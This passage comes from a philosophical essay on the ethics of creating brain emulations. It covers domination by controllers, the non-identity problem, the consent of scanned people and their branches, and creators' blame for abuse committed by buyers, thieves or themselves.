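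He then describes a Dalit, a member of the castes once called untouchable, drawing water from a village well that higher castes also use. The man is strong and carries a knife, so no single villager could stop him. Every villager has come to reject caste, and the man never thinks he is in danger. But the villagers could still attack him together. Only their convictions have changed, and republicans do not accept convictions as a control, so on republican premises the villagers dominate him.

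Everyone who lives among other people is in this position, including kings and generals, because some group could always combine against them. If the state protects them, the same problem arises with the state's own power. Pettit says that this power does not dominate citizens as long as the people could join together to resist it, but people who could do that could also join together against any one citizen. Simpson concludes that republican freedom is impossible, even in a society of saints, and that a workable idea of freedom has to let us rely on other people's virtue.

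That is very close to a defence of GENIE 1. If even a free citizen depends on the decency of those around them, the child's dependence on Balthasar's decency does not by itself show that something has gone wrong. But the degree of dependence is very different. A village mob has to form, and any member might back out or warn the victim. Balthasar needs nobody's agreement, and neither does an administrator with sole access to an emulation.

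Lovett and Pettit answer that Simpson fails to distinguish people who are already able to act together from people who could become able to. Suppose a woman runs through a park every evening, and any two of her neighbours could attack her successfully if they cooperated. Even if two of them want to, they can't do it unless each knows that the other wants to and both know of a plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society, a would-be attacker would take a serious risk by raising the subject, so two random neighbours do not dominate her. White customers in a segregated café in the American South did dominate a black man who came in for coffee, because they all knew that if one of them told him to leave, the rest would help throw him out.

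This reply is convincing about neighbours in a park, but less reassuring about emulations. A host might split the password to an emulation among three administrators so that none of them could alter the emulation alone. But colleagues know each other, talk every day and have a procedure for combining their parts of the password. They already meet the condition about a plan, and they would soon discover any wish they shared. On Lovett and Pettit's account, they may well dominate the emulation as a group. Three rival organisations with no routine way of combining their parts would be more like the runner's neighbours.

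The reply also leaves open how much protection is enough. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* (2023), Moen thinks republican freedom might be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague to be sure.

### Possibilities that people can ignore

Ingham and Lovett try to make the demand more precise with a model in which *v* is how much a powerful person values stopping somebody from doing something, and *c* is the burden of stopping them. The powerful person intervenes if *v* is greater than *c*. Both a flatmate and a slave owner could lock someone indoors. The flatmate would face a long prison sentence, so only a deranged flatmate would do it. The slave owner would only have to walk across a hot lawn to give an order, so a passing whim is enough. For Balthasar, *c* is the effort of pressing a button.

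Some value of *v* would always be high enough, so a republican who took every possibility seriously would find domination everywhere. Ingham and Lovett therefore ignore a possible set of preferences if making it common knowledge that the powerful person lacks them would change nothing important. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Everyone already assumes that your flatmate would not go to prison to keep you indoors, so nobody would behave differently if this became common knowledge. But if it became common knowledge that a slave owner would never interfere, his slaves could stop trying to please him. The slave owner therefore dominates his slaves, but the flatmate does not dominate you.

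Whether Balthasar dominates the child in Chomanski's GENIE 1 depends on whether everyone's perfect justice is already common knowledge, which the story does not specify. If it is, announcing that Balthasar will never misuse the device would change nothing, so on this test he does not dominate the child. If people are just but unsure of one another, he probably does. At best, real hosts are just but other people cannot be sure of it. An employer might hesitate to hire an emulation whose host could pause it halfway through a job, even if the host never would.

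Ingham and Lovett say that a gentle husband with a legal right to stop his wife from working dominates her even if there is no chance that he will use it, because employers who do not know this will not bother to recruit her. Jafarov and Huseynli (2022), in *Republican freedom, domination, and ignorability*, reply that the employers then become part of what stands in her way, and there is a high probability that someone or something will frustrate her. The example therefore fails to show that domination is independent of probability. The same reply applies to the emulation that nobody will hire.

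Their other objection is more damaging. They imagine a terminally ill wife so depressed that she doesn't care whether her husband locks her in, and nobody else cares either. Learning that he would never do it would change nobody's behaviour, so by this test he does not dominate her, although he could lock her in whenever he liked. A company could deliberately create the same situation by editing an isolated emulation until it no longer minded being switched off. The company's power would then pass the test because the company had used it in one of the worst ways possible. Ingham and Lovett published a rejoinder in 2022, but a test that depends on how people behave looks unsafe wherever one party can rewrite the other's behaviour.

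### From domination to creation

Even if the republicans are right that Balthasar dominates the child, it does not follow that he should have turned the genie down. Lovett and Pettit treat the absence of domination as a good, usually because it contributes to a person's wellbeing, and parents often have children who they know will lack some good. A couple in nineteenth-century England who had a daughter could expect the law to put her under a husband's power, but few people would say they wronged her by having her.

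The couple, however, did not hold that power and could not abolish it. A creator who keeps control of an emulation chooses to become its master. That choice matters if domination is a wrongful way to treat somebody as well as a bad condition to be in. A paper listed on PhilArchive distinguishes "outcome" and "relational" conceptions of domination, and argues that both make sense even for future people whose lives will never overlap with ours. Emulations are an easier case, since they and their creators will usually exist at the same time.

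If it were wrong to create anyone whom somebody else will dominate, the English couple would be doing wrong, and so would all parents if Simpson is right that no one escapes domination. A narrower rule against creating people in order to be their master avoids both results. But the case for any such rule is weaker when the person could not exist without being dominated, because refusing to create an emulation frees nobody. The definition of domination does not settle whether a worthwhile life would excuse the creator.

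Chomanski's verdict on GENIE 1 is consistent with the much more permissive view that only abuse is wrong. Defenders of that view have to explain what is wrong with owning a contented slave whom the owner will certainly never mistreat. They might say, as Niko Kolodny does, that slavery marks the slave as an inferior, an explanation Simpson is sympathetic to. According to Lovett and Pettit, Kolodny thinks a firm disposition not to use one's power is enough to prevent this kind of subordination. If so, a just Balthasar could treat the child as an equal despite the device, but a company could not treat its emulations as equals while listing them as property, even if it treated them well.

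A middle view is that creating an emulation can be permissible, but whoever holds power over it must give that power up or put it under somebody else's control. This view fits republican thinking best. Republicans respond to a husband's power over his wife by demanding better laws, not by concluding that people shouldn't have daughters. For an emulation of an adult, the duty would begin at once. The controller could not fulfil it by simply walking away, because an emulation that nobody runs is as good as dead. They would have to keep supplying the computer while losing the freedom to misuse their power over the emulation.

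Sometimes the holder cannot give up the power. Before John Stuart Mill married Harriet Taylor in 1851, he wrote a formal protest against the powers that the law would give him over her, and promised never to use them, since he had no legal way to renounce them. By Lovett and Pettit's standard he dominated her anyway, because whether he kept the promise still depended on his will. Taylor at least knew the law and chose to marry him, whereas the child in GENIE 1 makes no such choice. Balthasar can neither destroy the device nor hand it back, so he could only promise the child, as Mill promised Taylor, not to use his power. If creators have a duty to give up their power, his case for accepting the offer is therefore weaker than Chomanski allows, and so is the case of anyone who makes an emulation knowing that its controllers will never be able to give up theirs.

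## Does a good life, or the scanned person's consent, excuse it?

Suppose a company scans an accountant's brain and runs the emulation for sixteen hours a day. The company keeps everything the emulation earns and could sell or delete her at any time. But it gives her a pleasant virtual flat and clients she likes, and she says she is glad to exist. When critics accuse the company of exploiting her, it replies that it would never have made her on any other terms, so she has lost nothing. It adds that the woman it scanned agreed to this, and that the emulation remembers agreeing.

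If a good life or the scanned person's consent excuses creating the emulation, the controllers' likely behaviour matters much less than Chomanski thinks, because a creator could foresee exploitation and still be justified in going ahead.

### The slave child

Philosophers have argued about replies like the company's first one since *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (Kavka 1982) described a couple who sign a binding contract, for $50,000, to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a wealthy man's slave. The child suffers in slavery but has a life worth living. Kavka calls the couple's conduct outrageous, and most people agree, but it is hard to explain how they wronged the child. If they had refused the money and had a child anyway, they would almost certainly have conceived at a different moment, from a different egg and sperm. Some other child would have been born free, and the slave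 child would never have existed.

This is an example of the non-identity problem, the puzzle of how an act can wrong a person who would not have existed without it and whose life is worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the puzzle to an idea that Derek Parfit put as "what is bad must be bad for someone". Suppose that an act is wrong only if it is bad for somebody, and bad for somebody only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Then the couple did nothing wrong, because the slave child would not otherwise have existed. That conclusion looks absurd, even though the premises look reasonable. The company needs the same premises to show that it did nothing wrong to the accountant.

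### Could the company have made her on better terms?

The slave child's existence depends on exactly when conception happened, but the company can create the same emulation from a stored scan today or in ten years, on its own computers or a charity's. If the company could have started the accountant from that scan with wages and legal protection, she could have had a better life, so it is false that she has lost nothing.

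The company will say that it would never have paid for the scan without the prospect of her labour. Melinda Roberts answers the same argument in Kavka's case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The couple could have refused the contract and still conceived at the same moment, so that the same child was born free. That was very unlikely, but beforehand it was just as unlikely that they would have that particular child under the contract. If the couple insist that they would have had no child without the money, they are predicting their own choice, which does not show that they had no better option.

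The case against the company does not depend on Roberts's reasoning about probability, which critics dispute. The scan largely determines who will wake up, so if the company had chosen to create a free emulation, it would almost certainly have created this same one.

Velleman (2008) would deny that even this proves harm. In *Persons in Prospect*, he argues that people have no self-interest in an alternative life that diverged from theirs at the start, because no memory or other flow of information connects the two. A child born poor can't regard a richer start as something taken from him. But the accountant remembers the days before the scan, when a free life and an exploited one were both possible. If those memories are really hers, she can regard the free life as one she might have had. Her complaint therefore looks stronger than the child's, even by Velleman's standard.

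The company's reply therefore works only if nobody could have run the scan on better terms. That might be true if the only government with suitable computers enslaved every emulation. It might also be true if the only alternative to harmful safety tests was to make no emulation at all, as Bradley and Saad imagine Emma's makers claiming. The rest of the argument assumes that the company was in this position.

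### Did the company wrong her by making her?

Some philosophers accept the absurd-looking conclusion. David Boonin holds that creating someone with a life worth having does not wrong them. He thinks the slave child seems to prove otherwise because, in ordinary life, people who are badly off have usually lost something through somebody's act, so we see a victim whenever we see a bad life. The problem with this explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that philosophers have kept the distinction between being badly off and being made worse off in mind since Parfit drew it, and they still think such choices are wrong.

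But even if Boonin is right, the non-identity problem could excuse a creator who goes on to control an emulation only for making it, not for how they treat it afterward. Once the accountant is running, she already exists, and the company can decide each day whether to pay her. The wealthy man can likewise free his slave on any day. The non-identity problem could excuse the couple for conceiving the child without excusing the man for keeping the child as a slave.

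The company might answer that the accountant's continued existence does depend on her unpaid work, because it would switch her off if she stopped making money. But that defence amounts to a threat to switch her off unless she works for its profit. In Vrousalis's pit example, someone with a rope could similarly demand a lifetime of labour for rescuing the person stuck there. The company's conduct is worse than the rope holder's because the company also created the accountant's predicament.

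#### Rights

James Woodward thinks an act can violate someone's rights without leaving them worse off. In his example, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane then crashes and kills everyone aboard, so the refusal saved Smith's life, but the agent still wronged him. Similarly, if everyone has a right not to be a slave, the couple violated their child's right even though the child gained a life worth living. Archard (2004) generalizes this reasoning in *Wrongful Life*. On his account, I violate a child's right to something if I knowingly and avoidably put her in a situation where she cannot enjoy it, which I can do by creating her. If the accountant has a right not to be property, the company wronged her, however glad she is.

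Parfit doubted that an act seriously violates someone's rights if they don't regret it. When surgeons perform urgent heart surgery on an unconscious patient, we assume the patient would waive any objection. Velleman replies that a child does not waive its birthright by being glad to have been born. An emulation's waiver is even harder to trust. The accountant's employer can adjust her mood, and she knows it can delete her if she complains.

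Another objection is that the rights view condemns too many people. An enslaved couple may have a child who will certainly be a slave too. Their child is as unfree as the child in Kavka's story, but it seems harsh to say that these parents did wrong. Liberto suggests the difference is that Kavka's couple exploit their child, treating it unfairly to collect $50,000, while the enslaved couple take nothing from theirs.

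The same distinction applies to emulations. A dying woman's family might be able to have her emulated only in a country where the state owns all emulations and puts them to work. If they go ahead, they may be making a terrible mistake, but only the state is exploiting her. The accountant's company is much more like Kavka's couple. But Liberto's account does not cover a creator who neglects an emulation without profiting from it, so we need another explanation of what that creator did wrong.

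Ingmar Persson points out that parents' rights, including a right to decide whether to have children, may clash with a child's right not to be born into certain conditions. The clash is much less serious when the creator is a company. As Bradley and Saad observe, a company has no welfare, so making an emulation cannot enrich the company's life as raising a child enriches a person's.

#### Harm without loss

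Other philosophers still hold that the child is harmed, but they change the definition of harm. *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem* (Gardner 2014) describes these views, on which creating people can harm them even if their lives are well worth living. Elizabeth Harman's version counts causing somebody pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death as harm, whether or not they end up better off overall. By this standard, the company harms the accountant if the long hours exhaust her, and again if it deletes her. But keeping her wages is not on the list, so a cheerful, well-rested emulation could work unpaid for a thousand years without suffering any of the harms Harman names.

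Shiffrin (1999), in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, gives consent a larger role. If someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a present and it hits you, you have been harmed, even though the gold benefits you far more than the injury hurts you. Shiffrin thinks people may injure an unconscious stranger to save the stranger from something worse, but not merely to make the stranger richer. Nobody is in danger before they exist, so a creator is not rescuing anyone, and the person created had no chance to refuse.

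On this view, the company is answerable for every serious burden it placed on the accountant, and her being glad afterwards does not count as consent. A problem with the view is that it also makes ordinary births morally doubtful, since every child will suffer serious harms it never accepted. Critics also question whether harm in this sense matters morally. The heart surgeon's patient ends up with a cut chest, which is a bad state to be in, but nobody thinks the surgeon was wrong to operate.

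#### The creator's attitude

Kavka looked for the fault in the couple's reasons. Kant held that we must never treat people merely as a means, and Kavka extended this to creating people. The couple created a child merely as a means of getting money. The company created the accountant to bill her clients, so it seems equally guilty, however happy she is.

Velleman reaches a similar verdict for a different reason. He thinks that being created can neither harm nor benefit anyone, but that creators throw somebody into a predicament, because a human life goes well only with a great deal of work and help. Someone who pushes a child into the deep end of a swimming pool has to get wet rescuing it, and may not leave the rescue to bystanders for convenience. Creators must also show "due consideration" for the importance of human life, which he compares to art as something "worth creating well if worth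 creating at all".

Unlike Velleman's swimmer, a baby who has everything to learn, the accountant already has an adult's skills but lacks hardware. If Velleman's reasoning applies to her, her creator owes her computing time and a safe place to run, and must not sell her to the highest bidder because supporting her has become a nuisance.

Attitudes alone are a poor guide to what a creator may do. David Wasserman thinks that parents who never consider the difficulties a child will face do wrong, while parents who weigh them carefully may have the same child innocently. His view would imply that two companies could give two emulations identical lives and only one company would have done wrong. That may be tolerable as a judgement of character, but the sincerity of Emma's makers does not help her. Good intentions are also easy for a company to claim and hard for anyone else to check.

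Liberto's explanation fits the accountant's case best. The company knowingly put her in a position where it could take her labour without paying her, and it did so because it wanted that labour. She can complain of this on her own behalf even if she isn't miserable.

### Can pleasure make up for the rest?

The company could try to improve its case by giving the emulation enough pleasure to outweigh whatever harm it did to her, so that her life as a whole was good. Bradley and Saad discuss this proposal, which Eric Schwitzgebel has called hedonic offsetting.

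Companies probably would not give emulations a good life. Some farmers give their cattle a pleasant life before slaughter, but most shoppers buy cheaper meat from animals that had no such life, and buyers of emulated labour would probably choose the cheaper option too.

Their objection of principle comes from Schwitzgebel. Suppose he supports a large pay rise that a colleague would not have got without him, then steals $1,000 from her. She is still better off for having known him, but he can't cite the pay rise to justify the theft. Even if he gave the money back or offered her something she would accept in return, he would still have wronged her. Likewise, a few years of computer games would not erase the wrong of deluding Emma or ending her life.

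The comparison is imperfect because the colleague could have had the pay rise without the theft, whereas the company claims that the accountant could not have had her life without the exploitation. Schwitzgebel's example therefore does not refute someone who uses the non-identity argument to defend creating her. It is a much stronger objection to what the company does afterwards. By then, her existence and her pleasant flat are benefits she already has, like the pay rise, and each month's unpaid work is like another theft.

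Copying creates a further problem, because one person's pleasure cannot compensate another for suffering. Suppose the company starts a thousand emulations from the accountant's scan and puts each through an hour of frightening tests. It then deletes 999 of them and gives the last one a century of luxury. The 999 had nothing except the bad hour, even though the project produced about 876,000 good hours and only 1,000 bad ones. Bradley and Saad expect the same of Emma's early versions, which her makers would destroy before any compensation began.

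Even the survivor's gladness is weaker evidence than it seems. Velleman argues that people are biased against regretting their own existence, for reasons that have no bearing on whether anyone should have created them. The accountant may have decided only that her life is worth continuing, not that it was right to start it on those terms.

### Whose consent was it?

The company's two replies rest on contradictory assumptions. It can claim to have given the emulation existence in return for her work only if she is a new person, since the woman it scanned already existed. But the signature on the consent is the emulation's own only if she and the scanned woman are the same person.

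Experts disagree about which is true. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work in biostasis, the preservation of human bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them later. They invited 46 people and received 22 replies between April and June 2025. They asked respondents to imagine an emulation of themselves made as well as possible, or to answer the way someone they knew who had signed up for preservation might.

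| Would the emulation be a genuine revival, with continuity of experience? | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 (59%) |
| Lean towards thinking that it would | 3 (14%) |
| Unsure | 1 (5%) |
| Lean towards thinking that it would not | 1 (5%) |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 (18%) |

So 73% at least leaned towards revival and 23% leaned against it. The sample is tiny, and the researchers recruited participants through their own networks and the speakers at a biostasis conference, so it probably contains more optimists than the wider scientific community. Philosophers were more divided in another survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, which asked about the teletransporter, an imaginary machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. 40.1% called this death and 35.2% called it survival.

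The figures don't show who is right, but they suggest that many people who volunteer for emulation will think they are taking the risk themselves. If they are mistaken, they will have signed away another person's freedom in good faith.

Asking the emulation would not settle the matter, because its answer would reflect what the scanned person already believed. One respondent noted that a faithful copy of someone enthusiastic about emulation would stay enthusiastic, while a copy of a sceptic would be dismayed to find out what it was.

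### If the emulation is the same person

On the view that most favours the company, the emulation is the same person as the accountant who was scanned. She therefore consented, which answers Shiffrin's complaint that nobody asked. Her consent also gives her a reason to honour the bargain, since people should generally keep promises they make freely.

Consent to a scan does not cover whatever happens afterwards. Volunteers in medical trials can withdraw, and courts do not enforce contracts of slavery. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that the principle of freedom cannot require that people be allowed to give it up. An emulation may have no practical way to withdraw, because its controller can ignore it or restore a saved state from before it changed its mind. The first volunteers also could not give well-informed consent, because nobody could tell them what being an emulation is like.

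The scanned woman may also have been dying. If so, the company may have saved her life, and its offer was again like offering a rope to someone in a pit. The company could exploit her because she had good reason to accept almost any terms.

Chomanski suggests that people could protect themselves before the scan by signing contracts with protective agencies. The suggestion is meant for the case where the emulation is the same person, but a protective contract doesn't require that. People buy insurance for their children and set up trusts for unborn grandchildren, and nobody objects that the beneficiary is someone else. Identity matters when a contract takes something away from the emulation, such as its wages or its right to leave. So a careful creator could insist on a protective contract before every scan, whether or not the emulation would be the same person, and let the emulation accept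 or refuse any term that burdens it.

### If the emulation is a branch

If the scan did not destroy her brain, the accountant would live on alongside her emulation. Either way, the company could start several emulations from one scan, and several people would then remember signing the same contract.

Parfit described a similar situation, the Branch-Line Case. A machine scans him and builds a replica on Mars, but leaves his original body on Earth with a damaged heart that will kill him within days. The replica promises by videophone to look after his family and finish his book. Parfit claimed his prospects are about as good as ordinary survival, though he admitted this was hard to believe. He thought the replica's survival would be worth much less to him if it had been living its own life for forty years.

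Velleman thinks Parfit was wrong even about the first few days. He argues that a person can think of the child in their memories as "me" because the child's experiences left traces in their mind. Parfit and his replica can both remember the man who stepped into the machine, but neither can remember what has happened to the other since the scan, so they have no such link to each other.

Velleman was writing about survival, but his account suggests a rule for consent. An agreement made before the scan has some claim on every branch, because each remembers making it from the inside. An agreement made after the scan can bind only the branch that makes it. The living accountant can't extend her emulation's contract by ten years, and the emulation can't sell the accountant's house. This seems right, because consent is meant to let those who will bear a burden decide whether to bear it, and after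 the scan the living woman bears none of her emulation's burden.

Even an agreement made beforehand may be unfair to some branches. Suppose the company pays the accountant $100,000 and makes ten emulations. Eleven people will remember signing, but only one will go home with the money, and the other ten will go to work. If she signed because she was sure she would be the one going home, she passed the burden to the emulations rather than accepting it herself. She would have shown more seriousness by asking the company to pay them.

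A clause about deletion would be especially hard to interpret. McKenzie and colleagues report that some supporters of emulation regard each branch as a distinct person from the moment it splits off, so that deleting it is a death. Others think identity lies mainly in memories, so deleting a branch may be acceptable if its memories survive. A volunteer who signed the clause would be agreeing to a series of killings on the first view, but to very little loss on the second.

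### If the emulation is someone new

If the emulation is a new person, she accurately remembers the signing in the clinic, except that someone else signed. That signature binds her no more than her mother's would. Parents can make decisions for their children, but only in the children's interests, and the accountant's contract mainly serves the company.

The scanned woman's agreement would still be useful evidence, because the emulation starts with the same values and might well agree if asked. The company should therefore wake the emulation, tell her the truth and give her a real choice. The choice is not real if refusing to work means deletion, so the company would have to be ready to run her, at least for a time, without getting anything back. If it can't afford to do that, then on this view it has a reason not to make her.

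### Engineered consent

An emulation's makers could avoid refusals by editing it until it says yes. Bradley and Saad give several reasons to doubt that such consent would be worth anything. One is that Emma's makers would need her permission for the editing itself, before the editing had made her willing to give it. They also can't rely on consent from the people they scanned, because they built her from the averaged brains of thousands of eager volunteers, and no single volunteer's consent could count as hers.

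Consent is a stronger defense for an emulation of one adult, because the accountant could approve the editing before the scan if she and the emulation are the same person. Bradley and Saad's other doubts still apply. Consent has to be informed, and Emma's makers must deceive her to test her. Consent to serious harm that mainly benefits others also requires stronger evidence than consent to ordinary treatment. Doctors, for example, require stronger evidence of consent from someone who offers a kidney to a stranger than from a patient who needs a routine procedure. And a mind that changes drastically may no longer agree to what it accepted earlier.

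A company might scan many volunteers and run only someone who already loves the job. This is better than editing an emulation to love it, since nobody engineered the volunteer's tastes. It is also better than creating something like Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft imagined by Schwitzgebel and Garza, whose makers design it to find its deepest joy in plunging into the sun. But Bradley and Saad argue that any such being should be able to reflect on its values and change them, and that treatment it once welcomed could become wrong if its values changed. Many people who love accountancy at thirty can't stand it at fifty, and they can resign, but an emulation might not be able to.

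qntm's short story "Lena" (2021) takes the form of an encyclopedia entry about a man whose consent runs out. Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, lets researchers scan his brain in 2031, and for years they copy the scan only with his permission. Then other people begin to share it without asking. American courts rule that he has no right to control its use, and it becomes the most widely copied brain scan in the world. Before he dies, he calls the upload the greatest mistake of his life and asks for the deletion of every copy.

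Each copy nevertheless wakes up as the man he was on the day of the scan, cheerful and eager to help with an experiment. His willingness fades as the work wears him down, but the operator can then start another copy from the same file, who is as eager as the last one was at first. Operators can therefore get sincere consent as often as they like from a man who has refused.

Under the rule suggested above for branches, the living Acevedo could not decide whether copies already running should die. He could withdraw his permission to start new ones, and he could say that he had agreed only to research by people he knew. The laboratory that scanned him had his permission, but most of the misuse came later, from people who had never asked for his permission.

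## Is the creator to blame for abuse that someone else commits?

Whether the laboratory that scanned Acevedo shares the blame for what strangers later did to his copies depends partly on how the strangers got them. A laboratory can give an emulation to a customer or partner who abuses it. It can also try to keep the emulation safe but lose it to a thief, to a government that seizes its computers, or to whoever buys the company or acquires its assets in bankruptcy. In both situations, the laboratory can say that somebody else chose to commit the abuse. A creator who keeps control and abuses the emulation personally can't say this, but that case raises the odder question of whether people should plan around their own future wrongdoing.

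### Does the abuser's free choice clear the creator?

Anglo-American law gives some support to the creator's excuse. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, quotes the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who held that a second person's "free, deliberate and informed intervention" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility. This principle applies only if the two are not acting together and the second person intends the harm or recklessly risks it.

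These conditions already limit the excuse. A buyer who sincerely believes that emulations feel nothing is not informed, so his cruelty would not clear the creator of blame. The creator would have even less of an excuse if it had told him this when selling the emulation.

The principle is also hard to justify as a moral rule. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish observed that people think recklessness about what another person may do is less serious than recklessness about a natural event, but he found the source of this view "a bit mysterious". Suppose one company keeps its emulations in a building with a one-in-ten chance of burning down, and another sells its emulations to a customer with a one-in-ten chance of deleting them for fun. On the view Kadish describes, the first company is more to blame if its emulations die, even though the emulations would have no reason to prefer the second company.

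Bazargan-Forward compares two careless employees of a construction company. One leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. The other forgets to lock the parking brake before a gale, and the wind pushes the bulldozer into something. Both employees contribute to damage they would have liked to avoid. Bazargan-Forward argues that their wish to avoid it doesn't make their carelessness less bad, whether a vandal or the wind completes the damage. He does think the vandal wrongs the employee as well as the owners of the damaged property, because the vandal uses the employee's mistake for a purpose the employee rejects, and so makes the employee liable to compensate the owners. But if the vandal escapes, the owners can still demand compensation from the employee.

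By the same reasoning, someone who steals an emulation wrongs both the emulation and its careless creator, and should be the first person made to pay for the harm. But if nobody can find the thief, the creator has to pay.

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, goes further. In his example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved, knowing that there is an 80% chance that Mouzone will die as a result. Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so. In a second version, Stringer fires the gun himself, again with an 80% chance of success. Blomberg argues that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both versions, because he intended and foresaw the death and his action brought it about. Omar is presumably fully to blame too, but that does not reduce Stringer's blame.

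Most creators would not be like Stringer, because they would not want anyone to abuse their emulations. Blomberg thinks people who recklessly or negligently bring about someone else's wrongdoing can also be to blame for it, but not fully.

A defender of Hart and Honoré's principle can reply that this makes people answerable for far too much. Every crime against a person depends on the victim having been born, and parents know that crime exists, yet nobody blames a murdered woman's parents for having had her. One possible answer uses Bazargan-Forward's definition of enabling. Under this definition, a person enables someone else's wrong only if their act significantly raises the probability of the wrong, the wrong would not have happened without the act, and they knew this or could have known it. Parents meet the second condition for every crime against their child, but in most places they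 do not expose the child to a high chance of slavery or torture, whereas someone who makes an emulation for a cruel buyer does expose it to that risk.

### Selling Emma

In Bradley and Saad's story, a company called OpenMind makes Emma and releases her to a market with a huge backlog of orders. It also prepares special editions for militaries and totalitarian regimes. Bradley and Saad argue that this exposes her to foreseeable suffering, from those buyers and from sadistic or indifferent private users, and that OpenMind plausibly wrongs her by doing so. This wrong is in addition to anything the company did to her in the laboratory.

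Hart and Honoré's principle might clear OpenMind of criminal responsibility for what a sadistic private customer does. It applies less well to the special editions, because a company that adapts a mind to a regime's requirements looks very much as if it is acting with the regime. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* summarises a classification that separates people who merely contribute to a wrong, with or without blame, from "co-principals", who carry it out jointly. OpenMind comes close to being a co-principal when it customises Emma for a secret police force, but probably only contributes when it sells her to a stranger who turns out to be cruel. On Blomberg's view, if OpenMind was only reckless, it would bear less than full blame for that stranger's cruelty. Still, a company with a million customers might bear some blame for thousands of separate cruelties.

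Bradley and Saad could accept Hart and Honoré's principle and still be right about the release. They claim that OpenMind should not have exposed Emma to the harm, whereas the principle determines who is responsible for harm after it has happened. Someone who hands a child to a known abuser has already done wrong, even if the abuser dies before harming the child. Bradley and Saad recognise that taking an undue risk with somebody can be wrong even when no harm results. This matters for Chomanski's argument too, because a scientist deciding whether to make an emulation needs to know what may happen to it. The scientist cannot ignore a likely torturer just because a court would later blame only the torturer.

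Selling Emma is also harder to defend than creating her. The non-identity problem might excuse her creation, as it might excuse Kavka's couple for conceiving the slave child. But it can't excuse the sale, because Emma would be better off if OpenMind kept her or found better customers.

OpenMind might try to protect Emma by making every customer sign a licence that forbids cruelty, but Bradley and Saad think it unrealistic to expect universal enforcement of such licences. OpenMind also couldn't guarantee her fair pay once she is on the market, or make sure that copies sold in a country where she has rights don't end up in one where she has none. OpenMind knows before it sells her that it may be unable to control what buyers do, and this is a reason not to sell.

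### Losing an emulation

A company that has an emulation stolen didn't choose the abuser, so its blame depends on how easily it could have foreseen and prevented the theft. If the thief gets past excellent security by a method nobody had thought of, the company has contributed to the abuse but isn't to blame for it. If the thief uses a former employee's password that the company never cancelled, the company is partly to blame, like a worker who leaves the keys in a bulldozer.

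Bankruptcy is a weaker excuse than theft, because new companies often fail. A founder who lists emulations among the company's assets can foresee that creditors may want to auction them. If soldiers seize the emulations by forcing an administrator to give up a password, the threat may excuse the administrator, but it doesn't excuse the directors, who had already chosen to build the data centre under a government known for taking whatever it wants.

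### What a maker owes that a stranger does not

So far, the argument has treated creators like strangers whose actions happen to help a wrongdoer. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that makers owe artificial minds more than they owe strangers, because a maker is responsible for the being's existence and, to a large extent, for its nature and circumstances, including whether it is happy or miserable. That responsibility also bears on whether the maker is to blame when someone else abuses the being. They liken the maker's duties to a parent's.

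One part of this argument applies less well to emulations. Whoever scans an accountant does not design her temperament, which comes from her earlier life. But the creator does decide whether to emulate her, whose computer she runs on, and who controls her. Those decisions expose her to abuse, so they are enough to support a duty to protect her.

If someone has a duty to protect another person, a third party's free choice to harm that person may not excuse them. A passer-by who fails to notice that a neighbour is violent may have done nothing wrong. But a parent who leaves a child with that neighbour without asking any questions can't use the neighbour's free choice as an excuse, because it was the parent's job to protect the child from such people. So even if Hart and Honoré's principle is fair between strangers, it is a poor guide to what creators owe emulations.

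Parents can pass on their duties by having a child adopted, but not by giving the child to anyone who asks. Similarly, a creator could responsibly transfer an emulation after checking who would control it and whether they could afford to keep running it. Auctioning it to the highest bidder would not be responsible.

### When the abuser will be the creator

A creator who plans to keep control may have more to fear from their own weaknesses than from thieves. Philosophers debating such cases usually start from Professor Procrastinate, an example in which a graduate student asks a professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees, she will freely put the work off and never do it, although she could do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the example to Holly Smith, who published it in 1978 under the name Holly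 Goldman. Jackson and Pargetter made it central to their defence of actualism in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986).

Suppose Nadia runs a small laboratory and wants to emulate a gifted chemist. She could pay the emulation fairly and let it rest whenever it likes. But she knows that she breaks promises when money is short. She expects that within a year she will start restoring the emulation to an earlier state every time it asks for a break, though nothing will force her to.

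| Outcome | Professor Procrastinate | Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Agrees and writes the review, and the student gets a first-rate job | Makes the emulation and treats it well |
| Second best | Declines, and the student gets mediocre advice elsewhere and a second-rate job | Makes no emulation |
| Worst | Agrees but writes nothing, and the student gets no job | Makes the emulation and exploits it |

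Actualists judge an option by what would actually happen if the person took it. If the professor agreed, the student would end up with no job, so actualists say the professor should decline. For the same reason, they say Nadia should not make the emulation. Possibilists say that a person should do whatever belongs to the best course of action open to her over time. On this view, the professor should agree and then write the review, and Nadia should make the emulation and then treat it well, assuming that a well-treated emulation is better than none. A possibilist who thinks that nobody has a duty to create happy people could say only that Nadia may make it.

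#### The case against each view

Possibilism can require acts that will lead to disaster. In a harsher version of the professor's case, the student will commit suicide if no job offer comes. Possibilists still say the professor should agree, even though she will let the student down. Christopher Woodard argues that nobody would reason like this about their own interests. A woman who knows that fear will keep her off a plane should not buy the ticket just because she could board.

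Critics usually complain that actualism lets people escape their duties by having a bad character. The professor gets out of writing a review because she is unreliable, and the student suffers for it. The complaint is less serious for Nadia, because if she makes no emulation, nobody goes without something she owed them. A dying volunteer who was counting on the scan might be an exception.

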